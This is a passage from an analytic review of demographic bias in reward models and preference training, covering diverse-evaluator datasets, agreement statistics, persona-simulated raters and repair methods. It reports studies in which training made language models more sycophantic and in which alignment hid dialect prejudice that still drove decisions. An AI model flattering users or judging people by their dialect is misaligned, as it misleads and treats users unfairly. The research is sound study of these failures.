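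The language model must write both kinds of answer during training before the reward can favour one. The Starling result suggests that a bias on a subject missing from the training prompts may have no effect. But Törnberg and colleagues found that partisan training carried over to policy areas they had left out, at least in one of their models, so a developer can't rely on leaving a subject out to prevent bias on it.

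A direct test would be to train two copies of one language model against two reward models that differ only in their base model or in a few thousand labels, then compare what the copies write. Christian and colleagues have published the reward models from their controlled experiments, so other researchers could start with them.

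## Whether an evaluator's group predicts their judgement

Developers who try to change a reward model by changing its evaluators usually recruit by demographic quota, such as equal numbers of men and women or a minimum share of Black evaluators. A quota broadens the views in a pool only if members of a group tend to judge answers alike, and differently from other people. Most preference datasets have too few people judging each answer to test this. Researchers at Google therefore built two datasets, DICES and DIVE, in which many people from different combinations of race, gender and age judged the same items.

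### Many groups judging the same items

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In the more balanced of its two parts, 123 people in the US each rated all 350 conversations. The team aimed for equal numbers across four racial or ethnic groups and three age groups, and later dropped 19 people for careless work, leaving 104. Each person answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and the team recorded that person's verdict as unsafe if any answer was "yes". The other part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from evaluators in India and the US.

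In one conversation, a user wrote "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agreed to wait. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that 70% of the 23 Black evaluators called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White evaluators. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap this large in a few percent of conversations, so a set of 350 should contain several such gaps. The history of lynching makes a real difference between the groups more likely here, but this example provides little evidence about the other conversations.

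Homan and colleagues found no clear difference between the main racial groups across all 1,340 conversations and 252 evaluators, after adjusting for gender, age, education and the phase of data collection. Combinations of race and gender mattered more. East Asian women's odds of calling a conversation unsafe were less than half those of White men, while South Asian women called conversations unsafe more often than White evaluators of either sex. However, the share of variation explained by the statistical model stayed at about 60% when race was allowed to interact with the other characteristics.

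DIVE covers image generators and has a larger pool. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited 637 people in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 of 1,000 pairs of a prompt and an image, which gave roughly 32 ratings per pair. They scored how harmful they found the pair themselves, and how harmful other people would find it. The table gives the chance that someone from the first group scores a pair higher than someone from the second, where 50% means no difference:

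| Groups compared | Harmful to me | Harmful to others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black and White | 57% | 53% |
| Women and men | 55% | 52% |
| Gen Z and Gen X | 50.3% | 50.2% |

All six differences were statistically significant, but the two for age are too small to matter. The gaps for race and gender roughly halved when the question was about other people's reactions, so the wording of a question can change how much groups appear to disagree.

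Rastogi and colleagues also tested whether the gaps would change a verdict. They repeatedly drew five evaluators from one group and five from everyone else, and compared the two average scores. Of the 450 pairs in the "bias" category, panels of South Asian, Latino or Black evaluators each tended to flag 24 to 28 (5% to 6%) that the other panel passed. That is a small share, but a company would want to know about those images.

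Both datasets probably contain more disagreement than everyday requests, such as those for recipes or help with a spreadsheet, would produce. Rastogi and colleagues favoured images on which earlier safety annotators had disagreed, and the DICES conversations were designed to be provocative.

### Krippendorff's alpha

A group can differ from others on average and still disagree a great deal internally. The usual measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

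alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is how often two evaluators give the same item different ratings. Expected disagreement is how often they would differ if they gave out the same mix of ratings at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when agreement is below chance. For ordered scales, a version of the formula gives more weight to large disagreements than to small ones.

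Alpha can be low even when evaluators usually agree, if one rating is much more common than the others. Suppose two thirds of ratings are "safe" and one third are "unsafe". Two random ratings differ with probability 2 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 44.4%. If evaluators differ 35.6% of the time, alpha is 1 − 35.6/44.4, or 0.20. They agree 64% of the time, compared with 56% by chance. Now suppose 95% of ratings are "safe". Two random ratings then differ 9.5% of the time. If evaluators differ 7.6% of the time, alpha is 1 − 7.6/9.5, again 0.20, although they agree 92.4% of the time.

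Alpha was 0.24 for the whole DIVE pool, and 0.33 to 0.44 within the groups that Ali and colleagues recruited. To learn whether groups matter, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, calculated alpha twice for each group, once for pairs of members and once for pairs made up of a member and an outsider. If a group shares a viewpoint, the first figure should be clearly higher. These are the results for race in DICES:

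| Group | People | Alpha among members | Alpha with outsiders | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latino | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| Black | 23 | 0.193 | 0.181 | 1.06 |
| Multiracial | 13 | 0.153 | 0.168 | 0.92 |
| White | 25 | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 |
| Asian | 21 | 0.145 | 0.166 | 0.87 |

Three of the five groups agreed slightly more with outsiders than among themselves. Only the Latino ratio was significantly above 1, with a difference of 0.026, or about one extra agreement in every hundred comparisons. Combining race with gender gave more extreme ratios, such as 1.26 for White men and 0.54 for Asian women, but each of these groups had only nine people. The White men agreed with one another largely because they preferred "safe" to "unsafe" by nearly three to one.

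Region made a clearer difference. Prabhakaran and colleagues also analysed 4,554 online comments that 4,309 people in eight regions had rated for offensiveness. Six regions had ratios significantly above 1, up to 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa. A company whose evaluators are all American might therefore gain more from recruiting abroad than from setting finer quotas at home. The gain would depend on the country, since Ali and colleagues found no significant difference between Germans and Americans. Agreement within regions was still low, with alphas of 0.09 to 0.14.

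### Group averages and individual people

A difference between group averages can be real and still predict very little about any one person's judgement. Suppose the harm scores for an image follow a bell curve in each of two groups, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Group A averages 2.5 and group B averages 2.75. A random member of B scores the image higher than a random member of A 57% of the time, which matches the largest gap in DIVE.

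With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference in average scores is 0.16 to 0.34, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Yet the two groups' score distributions overlap by 90%, and group membership accounts for only 1.5% of the variation in scores. Knowing someone's group reduces the typical error in guessing their score from 1.008 points to 1.000.

If a score of 3 or more counts as a complaint, 31% of group A and 40% of group B would complain. A developer planning for 1,000 users from each group should expect about 93 more complaints from group B. But the best guess for any individual in either group is that they won't complain, so knowing someone's group doesn't improve the guess.

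The lynching conversation is different because the best guess depends on the evaluator's race. Guessing "unsafe" for all 48 Black and White evaluators would be right for 25 of them, while guessing "unsafe" only for the Black evaluators would be right for 32.

### Predicting individual ratings

The ecological fallacy is inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested whether group labels help to predict individual ratings of toxic comments in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023). They trained a model on 111,780 ratings by 5,002 people, with a separate output layer for each person. They then added layers shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned people to these groups at random.

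The real groups predicted ratings no better than the random ones. For women's ratings, the model scored 62.23 without group layers, 62.25 with real gender groups and 62.41 with random groups, where 100 is perfect. However, the model had already learned from each person's own ratings, so the experiment does not show whether group labels would help predict the judgements of someone whose ratings the model had never seen.

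A later experiment did test strangers. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) combined five datasets, including DICES, into a set of 147,297 ratings of offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, safety and sentiment by 2,614 people. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to predict each rating, using the same kind of scoring layer as a reward model. Some versions received only the text. Others also received the evaluator's age, gender, race and education, or the evaluator's ID number.

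For familiar evaluators and new texts, demographics improved the predictions, but ID numbers improved them much more. Supplying both was no better than supplying the ID alone. For new evaluators, predictions from the text and demographics were barely better than predictions from the text alone.

The gain for familiar evaluators came mostly from people whose combination of characteristics was unique in the test data. If a dataset has only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number. The model had learned her habits, which were little help in predicting the judgements of other Hispanic women. A reward model given evaluators' demographics could do the same, so its developer should test it on evaluators who supplied none of the training data.

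However, Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which adding demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, while adding evaluators' ID numbers made them worse than using the text alone. They also note that group differences seem strongest when the content concerns the evaluator's own group, as when LGBTQ people judge homophobic posts. All the evaluators in their own five datasets were American, so they could not test whether nationality predicts more than race or gender does.

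Evaluators' attitudes may predict their judgements better than their demographics do. Orlikowski and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues on labelling sexism and misogyny, in which attitudes related to the task mattered more than demographics, though the study had only 600 training examples. The 2025 dissertation on pluralistic alignment also supports this, since learned clusters did better than demographic groups.

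Someone's views on sexism predict how they label sexist posts, which is unsurprising because the two questions are nearly the same. This overlap isn't a problem for a developer who just wants evaluators with a range of views. But it is hard to know which attitudes to ask about, since a general-purpose chatbot answers questions on thousands of subjects.

### Simulated evaluators

Because recruiting a diverse pool is expensive, some researchers instead ask a language model to judge as a member of a particular group would. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this with 23 open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, using the offensiveness, politeness and intimacy ratings from the collection Orlikowski and colleagues assembled. Each model rated a text with and without a line describing the evaluator, and the team compared the model's ratings with the real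 group's.

Without a profile, the models came closest to White and college-educated evaluators. A good profile would then move the ratings by as much as the real group differs from the overall average. The table shows both figures for instruction-tuned models, the kind that follow requests, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0.25 is one step of the original five-point scale:

| Group | Offensiveness: real difference | Offensiveness: effect of profile | Politeness: real difference | Politeness: effect of profile |
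| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.051 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | +0.005 | +0.020 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | +0.001 | +0.009 |

All of these profiles raised politeness ratings. Including combinations of race and gender, only 5 of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction of the real group's difference. Some of the real differences are so close to zero that their direction means little, so the sizes are more informative. For example, White evaluators rated politeness almost exactly at the average, but the White profile moved politeness ratings more than any other profile in the table.

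The profiles still brought the models' politeness ratings closer to people's. Without a profile, the models had rated the texts far less polite than people did (0.38 on average, compared with 0.58), so almost any increase improved the match. A developer who checked only for a better match could wrongly conclude that the models had captured each group's perspective.

On offensiveness, Occhipinti and colleagues write that profiles raised these models' ratings regardless of the group, but their figures show small decreases for White people and men. The female profile raised ratings by 0.039, although women's ratings barely differed from the average. The Black profile moved ratings in the right direction but too far, and the models' ratings matched Black evaluators' ratings less well with the profile than without it. The match, measured with the same formula that Elle used, fell by 0.074 for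 Black evaluators and by 0.087 for Black women, the largest drop in the study.

Models without instruction tuning did better, and profiles improved the average match for 10 of the 11 tested. Larger models were no easier to steer. None of the 23 models is among the strongest of late 2026. Newer ones may do better, but a developer should test them against real evaluators before relying on them.

Rastogi and colleagues got a more encouraging result with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. Adding a demographic profile raised the correlation between its harm ratings and people's from 0.02 to 0.23. But the correlation started near zero and rose by a similar amount for every group, so the longer prompt may simply have helped the model do the task. Giving the model the wrong profile would test this, because it should then do worse if it really uses the profile.

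A model can also contain information about groups without using it. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found that parts of Mistral-7B arranged demographic groups in a way that resembled their real differences in Pew surveys, with correlations of up to 0.63. Yet replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the model's predicted survey answers by less than 2% of their error.

In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) studied which human evaluators a model resembles when it judges without a profile. For each of four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, they collected the cases where the model chose a label that none of the text's evaluators had chosen. They summarised how unusual these choices were in three numbers, did the same for each person's ratings, and ranked people by their similarity to the model. If groups made no difference, about 25% of each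 group would be in the most similar quarter.

When the team built the models' summaries from three other datasets, about 22% of men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa were in that quarter, the lowest share of ten groups. Women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania had the highest share, about 29%. The men were also the largest group in the pool, with 169 people. Lai and colleagues conclude that recruiting more people from a group is not enough to align a model with it.

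That conclusion goes too far. The researchers used ready-made models and didn't train any of them on the pool's ratings, so the size of the group couldn't have affected the models. The pattern also didn't hold on the one dataset that these evaluators had rated, where the share of young African men in the most similar quarter ranged from 13% for one model to 27% for another. On the other datasets, all four models gave almost identical figures, which suggests that the method measured something about the evaluators' ratings more than about the models.

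### Whom to recruit

Quotas are still useful for reasons that don't depend on prediction. An auditor needs evaluators from known groups to measure an agreement gap, and the moral case for giving women a say doesn't require women to agree with one another. But a population quota may barely change the verdicts. Suppose five people vote on the lynching conversation, and each group calls it unsafe as often as it did in DICES:

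| Evaluator pool | Chance that at least three of five say "unsafe" |
| --- | --- |
| All White | 25% |
| One in eight Black, the rest White | 32% |
| All Black | 84% |

For a specific harm like this, a developer should recruit enough of the people it affects that it can report their ratings separately. For contested political questions, sampling by party or relevant attitudes is a more direct way to include missing views than relying on a mix of ages and genders.

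More ratings per item would also help. Aroyo and colleagues note that most annotation tasks use three to five people per item. If a group is evenly split, the margin of error on its share of "unsafe" ratings is about 44 percentage points with five people and 20 with 25. But a fixed number of ratings would then cover fewer items. With five evaluators per item, 10,000 ratings would cover 2,000 items, compared with only 400 with 25.

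As a compromise, Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that the developer first run a pilot in which a broad pool rates the same small set of items, then recruit by the characteristics that divided the raters. They would give priority to the characteristic that produces the group with the highest ratio of agreement among its members to agreement with outsiders. This rule favours small groups with erratic results, such as the nine White men in DICES, so the developer should repeat the pilot with new people before spending the rest of the budget.

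A diverse pool of evaluators also doesn't remove the need for specialists. In 30% of all DICES conversations, the evaluators' majority verdict was "safe" but trust-and-safety experts had labelled the conversation unsafe overall. The reverse happened in 4%. Some of these differences may reflect company policy more than real danger, but a majority vote is a poor way to find out whether medical advice is wrong.

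## Whether repairs reduce bias or move it

Sceptics argue that a repair mostly trains a model to pass the test its developer uses to check for bias. Their strongest evidence comes from Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025). *Aligned but Blind* compared a version of Meta's Llama 3 70B that had only pretraining with one that also had alignment, the later training that aims to make a model helpful and harmless and usually includes human feedback. When prompts asked directly how far the model agreed that "black" is related to guilt, weapons or negative qualities, the pretrained version gave biased answers 49.6% of the time and the aligned version 8.1%. When prompts asked the model to match the words "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", the pretrained version matched "black" with the negative word 64.1% of the time and the aligned version 91.4%. An auditor who used only the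 direct questions would have reported a large improvement.

A repair aimed at one kind of bias can make a model score worse on another. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested repairs to language models with ICAT, a score that falls when a model prefers stereotyped or irrelevant sentences. Repairs aimed at racial bias lowered the ICAT score for race by 1.70 points on average, and lowered the score for professions, which they did not target, by 3.20 points.

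The second result uses ICAT, which combines stereotyping and language ability in one score. A model that picks the relevant sentence 90% of the time and has no preference for stereotypes scores 90. If it picked the relevant sentence only 86.8% of the time, its score would fall by 3.2 points without any new stereotyping. The repairs made the models worse on average, but the score alone can't show that bias moved from race to professions.

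### What it means for bias to move

A claim that bias has moved is useful only if an audit could show it to be false. Each kind of movement therefore needs its own evidence:

| Where the bias goes | What an auditor would see after the repair |
| --- | --- |
| To another group | Agreement or scores worsen for a group that the repair did not target |
| To an unmeasured cue | Stated identity has less effect, but names or dialect have more |
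| From open to hidden expression | The model makes fewer biased statements but more biased choices |
| From differences between models to differences within one | Separate models give more similar answers, but one model treats its users more differently |

In every row, something gets worse. A repair that halves the effect of stated identity and leaves the effect of dialect unchanged is incomplete, but it hasn't moved the bias. An auditor can tell an incomplete repair from one that moved the bias to dialect only by measuring the effect of dialect before and after the repair.

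Changing the evaluators can also move bias. When a different group becomes the majority in the evaluator pool, standard RLHF can neglect the former majority instead. Personalisation can move political differences into a single model, as it did when Törnberg and colleagues trained one on both parties' preferences with the user's party in the prompt.

### Adding identity statements at random

Kumar and colleagues tried to remove the effect of sentences such as "I am a woman" by adding them to the training data at random. They made three copies of each preference pair, added a randomly chosen prefix, which could be empty, to both answers in each copy, and kept the original label. A prefix that appears equally often on chosen and rejected answers doesn't help predict which answer evaluators chose, so training should push its effect on the score towards zero. The method assumes that the added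 sentence would not have changed anyone's choice.

In reward models built from Llama 2 7B, the repair greatly reduced the effect of prefixes on accuracy, which was its main target. It also nearly eliminated the preference between the man and woman prefixes. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed close to that of the unrepaired models.

However, the repaired models clearly preferred an answer with no identity statement to the same answer with one. On the Reddit data, the original models had ranked answers with the woman prefix highest and answers with no prefix lowest. Kumar and colleagues interpret the new preference as a sign that the models had become better at separating necessary from extraneous information. It could also be a small case of bias moving, from favouring one group over another to favouring people who don't mention their group. An answer that draws on the writer's experience as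 a Black woman might then score lower because it mentions her identity.

The new preference is probably weak. The team measured it with win rates, which don't measure the size of a score difference. A large penalty for an identity statement would also have reversed many rankings of good and bad answers, but the low cross-influence suggests that such reversals were rare. Publishing the average size of the score difference would show whether the preference is weak.

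The repair also worked less well on prefixes outside the training data. A model trained on racial prefixes was less affected by gender prefixes than an unrepaired model, but more affected than a model trained on gender prefixes. This was a fairly easy test of transfer because all the prefixes have the same form ("I am" followed by a group). A user's name or dialect is a very different kind of cue, so the result is only weak evidence that the repair would transfer to those.

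### Equalising the scores of different groups' answers

Li and colleagues built their repair, FaRM, on the answers that language models had written in the voices of different groups. They selected pairs of answers to the same question that the reward model scored very differently, then continued training the model to minimise

(1 − λ) × average of (r(x, a₁) − r(x, a₂))² + λ × ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here x is the question, and a₁ and a₂ are the answers in two groups' voices. The first term penalises any difference between the two answers' scores. The second penalises changes to the reward model's weights, θ, from their original values, θ₀. With λ = 1, the weights stay at θ₀. With λ = 0, the ideal solution gives every answer the same score, which treats all groups alike but makes the reward model useless. The developer has to choose a value in between.

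The results for two small reward models were:

| Measure | Gemma 2B, before | Gemma 2B, after | Llama 3.2 3B, before | Llama 3.2 3B, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement gap, averaged over nine characteristics | 0.059 | 0.034 | 0.055 | 0.031 |
| Average squared difference between scores | 0.534 | 0.078 | 2.671 | 0.447 |
| Benchmark accuracy: chat | 94.4% | 88.8% | 91.6% | 81.8% |
| Benchmark accuracy: hard chat | 40.8% | 37.8% | 84.9% | 73.9% |
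| Benchmark accuracy: safety | 49.9% | 45.4% | 92.7% | 87.5% |
| Benchmark accuracy: reasoning | 76.4% | 71.1% | 94.5% | 86.1% |

The average agreement gap fell by over two percentage points in both models. Li and colleagues report a loss of about 8% of reward-modelling ability and call it slight. But the Llama model's average accuracy across the four categories fell from 90.9% to 82.3%. Its share of wrong rankings therefore nearly doubled, from 9.1% to 17.7%, an increase most developers would be reluctant to accept.

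The large fall in squared differences is not good evidence of fairness. Multiplying all the Llama model's scores by 0.41 would produce the same fall without changing any rankings. The agreement gap is more informative because it depends only on rankings. But the team tried several values of λ and reported the version that did best on the test data, so a test on new data would probably show a smaller improvement.

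Some of the lost accuracy may be inherent in FaRM, because it trains the reward model to score an imitation that strays from the question as highly as a relevant answer.

### Closing a gap by levelling down

Li and colleagues report that agreement rose for groups that the reward models had served badly, but may fall slightly for some well-served groups, often majorities. A smaller gap can therefore hide a loss. Suppose a reward model agrees with group A 70% of the time and with group B 60% of the time, and each group makes up half the users:

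| | Agreement with A | Agreement with B | Gap | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any repair | 70% | 60% | 10 points | 65% |
| Mostly levelling down | 64% | 62% | 2 points | 63% |
| Reversing 35% of rankings at random | 56% | 53% | 3 points | 54.5% |
| Levelling up | 70% | 68% | 2 points | 69% |

In the second row, the gap shrinks by eight points, two from group B's gain and six from group A's loss. For every 1,000 comparisons by each group, the reward model matches 20 more of B's choices and 60 fewer of A's. Someone might still defend this trade, but reporting only the gap would make it look as good as the result in the last row, where neither group loses.

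The third row is worse, because random errors harm both groups while closing most of the gap between them. They do this by pulling every group's agreement towards 50%.

This effect could explain part of FaRM's success. The repair reduced the Llama model's benchmark accuracy from 40.9 to 32.3 points above chance, a fall of 21%. If random errors had moved its agreement with every group towards 50% by the same proportion, the average gap would have fallen from 5.5 to about 4.3 points. The gap actually fell to 3.1, so random errors would account for about half of the reduction. This estimate is rough, since benchmark pairs usually have a clearer winner than the PRISM pairs used to measure the agreement gap. Developers should still compare FaRM with an equally inaccurate version of the same reward model that has had no fairness training.

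### Building fairness into reward training

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, add a fairness rule while the reward model is learning from preference pairs. In the simplest version of their method, FARO, q is the average probability that the reward model gives to the answers a group's members chose. Training minimises

prediction loss + λ × (amount by which the difference in q between groups exceeds a set tolerance)

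The weight λ rises automatically while the difference is too large. Unlike FaRM, the method uses people's actual choices, and the reward model has to keep predicting them. Of two other versions, one applies the rule separately to correct and incorrect rankings, and the other applies it within categories such as age, where different treatment may be reasonable.

The team trained reward models on PRISM and tested them on BBQ questions where the right answer is "unknown". These are the results for the simplest version:

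| Starting model | Bias score, before | Bias score, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 42.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 59.0% | 59.2% |

Bias fell in all three, with almost no loss of accuracy. This is a better trade-off than FaRM's, although the tests differ. The main weakness is that the "before" figures come from the original language models, not from reward models trained on PRISM without the fairness rule, so ordinary training on PRISM might have produced some of the improvement.

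In a second test, the team used each reward model to choose the best of ten answers to prompts that mention people's identities. For Gemma, average toxicity fell to between 19% and 46% of its level without this selection, depending on the version of the rule. For the other two models, it stayed above 90% of that level.

Choi and colleagues also offer a proof that fairness carries over from the reward to the language model. It relies on the claim that if one reward has a smaller gap than another, training on it can't produce a language model with a larger gap. This doesn't hold in general. Suppose everyone in a group prefers the same answer to each prompt, the language model starts out equally likely to write either of two answers, and β is 0.1:

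| | Probability the reward model gives to A's preferred answers | Probability it gives to B's preferred answers | Gap in the averages | How often the trained model writes A's preferred answers | How often it writes B's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reward | 70% on every prompt | 90% on half the prompts, 60% on the rest | 5 points | 100% | 99% |
| "Fair" reward | 70% on every prompt | 90% on half the prompts, 50% on the rest | 0 points | 100% | 75% |

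The second reward satisfies the rule exactly, yet group B gets its preferred answer far less often than group A. This happens because the rule applies to average probabilities, while RLHF magnifies the score difference on each prompt. Real rewards may rarely behave like this, but a developer can't assume that a reward that is fair on average will produce fair outputs.

Under a second guarantee, the fairness gap can grow by at most √(2 × drift) during training, where drift is the divergence from the starting model. If a model moves from an even split between two answers to writing one of them 98% of the time, its drift is about 0.6 and the limit is about 1.1. A gap between two rates cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee provides no protection in this case.

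### Telling the reward model whose view to take

Prompting would be a much easier repair than retraining, if it worked. Elle tried three ways of telling reward models which group's view to represent. The first added a short self-description, such as a statement that the speaker was born female. The second instructed the model to answer as a member of the group. The third placed a survey question about the group's defining characteristic, with its answer, before the main question. Elle wrote prompts for 180 groups and checked whether they moved each reward model's scores closer to the target group's survey answers.

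Most models matched the target groups better without steering. The effect sizes were small (0.09, 0.15 and 0.06). The effects were statistically significant, but with so many comparisons even a trivial difference can reach significance.

The prompts also had inconsistent effects on stereotyping. Elle reports that, on StereoSet, steering made Beaver and LLM-Blender more likely to reward stereotyped sentences, made one OpenAssistant model less likely to do so, and barely changed the other two. The evidence of an increase is stronger for Beaver, since LLM-Blender mostly picked the stereotype even without steering. A developer who prompted Beaver to represent women better could therefore have increased its stereotyping.

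These reward models all date from around 2023, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. But when language models played evaluators, giving them a profile often moved their ratings too far or in the wrong direction, which suggests that a developer should check each group separately.

### A repair tested on a trained model's outputs

In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained language models on a repaired reward, which the studies of demographic repairs had not done. They targeted style and sycophancy rather than demographic bias, but the same approach could work for bias related to a dialect or an identity statement.

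A reward model's last layer turns its internal summary of an answer, h, into a score by multiplying it by a set of weights, w. The team found the direction C in which h tends to change as an answer gets longer, more confident or more flattering. They then subtracted some of that direction from the weights:

new w = w − λ × ((w · C) / (C · C)) × C

With λ = 1, the score no longer changes along C. The team chose λ separately for each attribute and limited how much accuracy the reward model could lose. No other part of the model changes, so the repair takes little compute.

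They used the original and repaired versions of RM-Mistral-7B to train two small language models with GRPO. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the answers:

| Language model | Reward used | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary length | Sycophancy | Average words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Repaired | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
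| Llama 3.2 3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Repaired | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Training on the original reward made both models wordier and more sycophantic, and the repair prevented most or all of this without lowering quality. This is good evidence that repairing a text reward can improve what a language model writes. Comparison with the untrained model shows how much of the problem the original reward caused.

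The most useful edit differed between datasets. On one benchmark, the edit that had worked best during development raised accuracy by 1.0 point, while an edit the method chose for that benchmark raised it by 6.0 points. Similarly, a repair based on an audit of legal questions may not suit a chatbot that mostly answers medical ones.

RM-Mistral-7B is also the reward model for which Li and colleagues found significant group differences on all nine characteristics. Measuring those differences again after the edit would be an easy way to test whether a style repair moves bias between groups. For instance, if older evaluators prefer longer answers, removing the model's preference for length could lower its agreement with them.

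### Open and hidden bias after alignment

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that alignment can hide a bias. The team gave 12 language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American Language (AAL) or White Mainstream English, and measured the probability each model assigned to adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy" as descriptions of the writer. These prompts never mentioned race. In a separate test, the team asked the models directly about African Americans.

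To study the effect of human feedback, they compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, scoring the adjectives that each model chose from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive):

| | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adjectives for African Americans, named openly | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Adjectives for writers of AAL | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The open bias disappeared, a statistically significant change, while the hidden bias stayed about the same, with no significant change. Human feedback therefore left the dialect prejudice in place but didn't increase it. The two models also differ in other ways, so feedback may not explain all of the drop in open bias. The comparison between model sizes looks more like bias moving from open to hidden, because larger models showed less open prejudice and more hidden prejudice than smaller ones.

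The prejudice also affected decisions. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in AAL and 62.1% when it was in White Mainstream English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for AAL and 22.8% for White Mainstream English. These rates combine all the models tested, most of which were not trained on human feedback, so they show that dialect affected the decisions but not that alignment increased the effect.

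Sun and colleagues found an increase in negative matches after alignment, but it may not be entirely racial. "Black" and "white" are also colours, and black has long been a symbol of evil in English. When the prompt made clear that the words were colours, the aligned model's rate of negative matches was 93.6%, almost the same as without the hint. When the researchers instead used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the rate fell to 38.5%, below the 50% expected from an unbiased model. The fall in openly biased answers should also be interpreted cautiously, because the pretrained model's rate of 49.6% is close to what random answering would give.

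The researchers think the aligned model fails to treat "black" as a possible reference to race, so the caution it learned in alignment never takes effect. To test this, they took the internal activity that the words produced when placed after the label "Race:" and inserted it while a smaller Llama 3 model did the matching task. Negative matches fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The insertion worked best in the early layers.

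This supports their explanation and casts doubt on repairs that train a model to ignore a group cue. Kumar and colleagues trained reward models to ignore identity statements, while Sun and colleagues reduced bias by making race more prominent. The two results are compatible if a model needs to recognise a group to avoid stereotyping it, but not to judge whether legal advice is sound. A developer would have to test both kinds of task.

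### Dialect bias in newer models

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) repeated the dialect test on Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model. These are newer than the models Hofmann and colleagues tested, though none was a leading model in late 2026. Each model rated 2,019 AAL tweets and their White Mainstream English translations from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness.

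The models still showed dialect bias. When they rated each tweet alone, they rated the White Mainstream English version as more articulate, with effect sizes of 0.59 to 0.69. Differences were small for most of Llama's traits. When the models saw both versions together, the differences usually grew, and DeepSeek-V3's average effect size rose by 52%. This matters for preference training because a language model acting as a judge often compares two answers side by side. A standard reward model scores each answer separately, so it may be less affected.

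Hidden bias was not always stronger than open bias. In side-by-side ratings, naming the dialects made the differences larger for DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI model. Kondapally and colleagues think this contradicts Hofmann and colleagues' earlier work, but the tests were different. Hofmann and colleagues named African Americans without showing any AAL, while the newer study named the dialect alongside tweets written in it, so its models received both cues at once. The newer study also didn't test versions of the models from before alignment, so it can't show whether alignment hid, reduced or increased the bias.

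The team then tried to repair Llama 3.1 8B by training it to give both versions of a tweet the ratings it had originally given the White Mainstream English version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the difference between versions shrank for half of the traits and grew for several others, including aggression and rudeness. When it rated them side by side, the difference shrank for four traits and grew for eight, including intelligence. The training data had contained only tweets rated one at a time, so the repair did not carry over to side-by-side ratings. The paper also gives inconsistent lists of which traits improved when tweets were rated one at a time, so the side-by-side result is safer to rely on.

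This is the clearest case of a demographic repair worsening some measures it did not target. A developer who checked only laziness or incoherence in single tweets would have called it a success.

Some of the problem may come from too little African American Language (AAL) in pretraining. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that AAL makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, partly because quality filters remove it disproportionately. Repairing the reward can penalise unfair judgements about AAL speakers, but it can't supply the examples a model would need to understand the dialect well.

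### How to tell reduction from movement

A developer should choose the groups, cues and measures before starting the repair, and keep them fixed. Otherwise, the developer can easily test twenty gaps and report only the three that shrank. The developer should also decide in advance how much agreement any group may lose. If the limit is two percentage points, the change from 70% and 60% to 64% and 62% fails because the first group loses six points, even though the gap shrinks from ten points to two.

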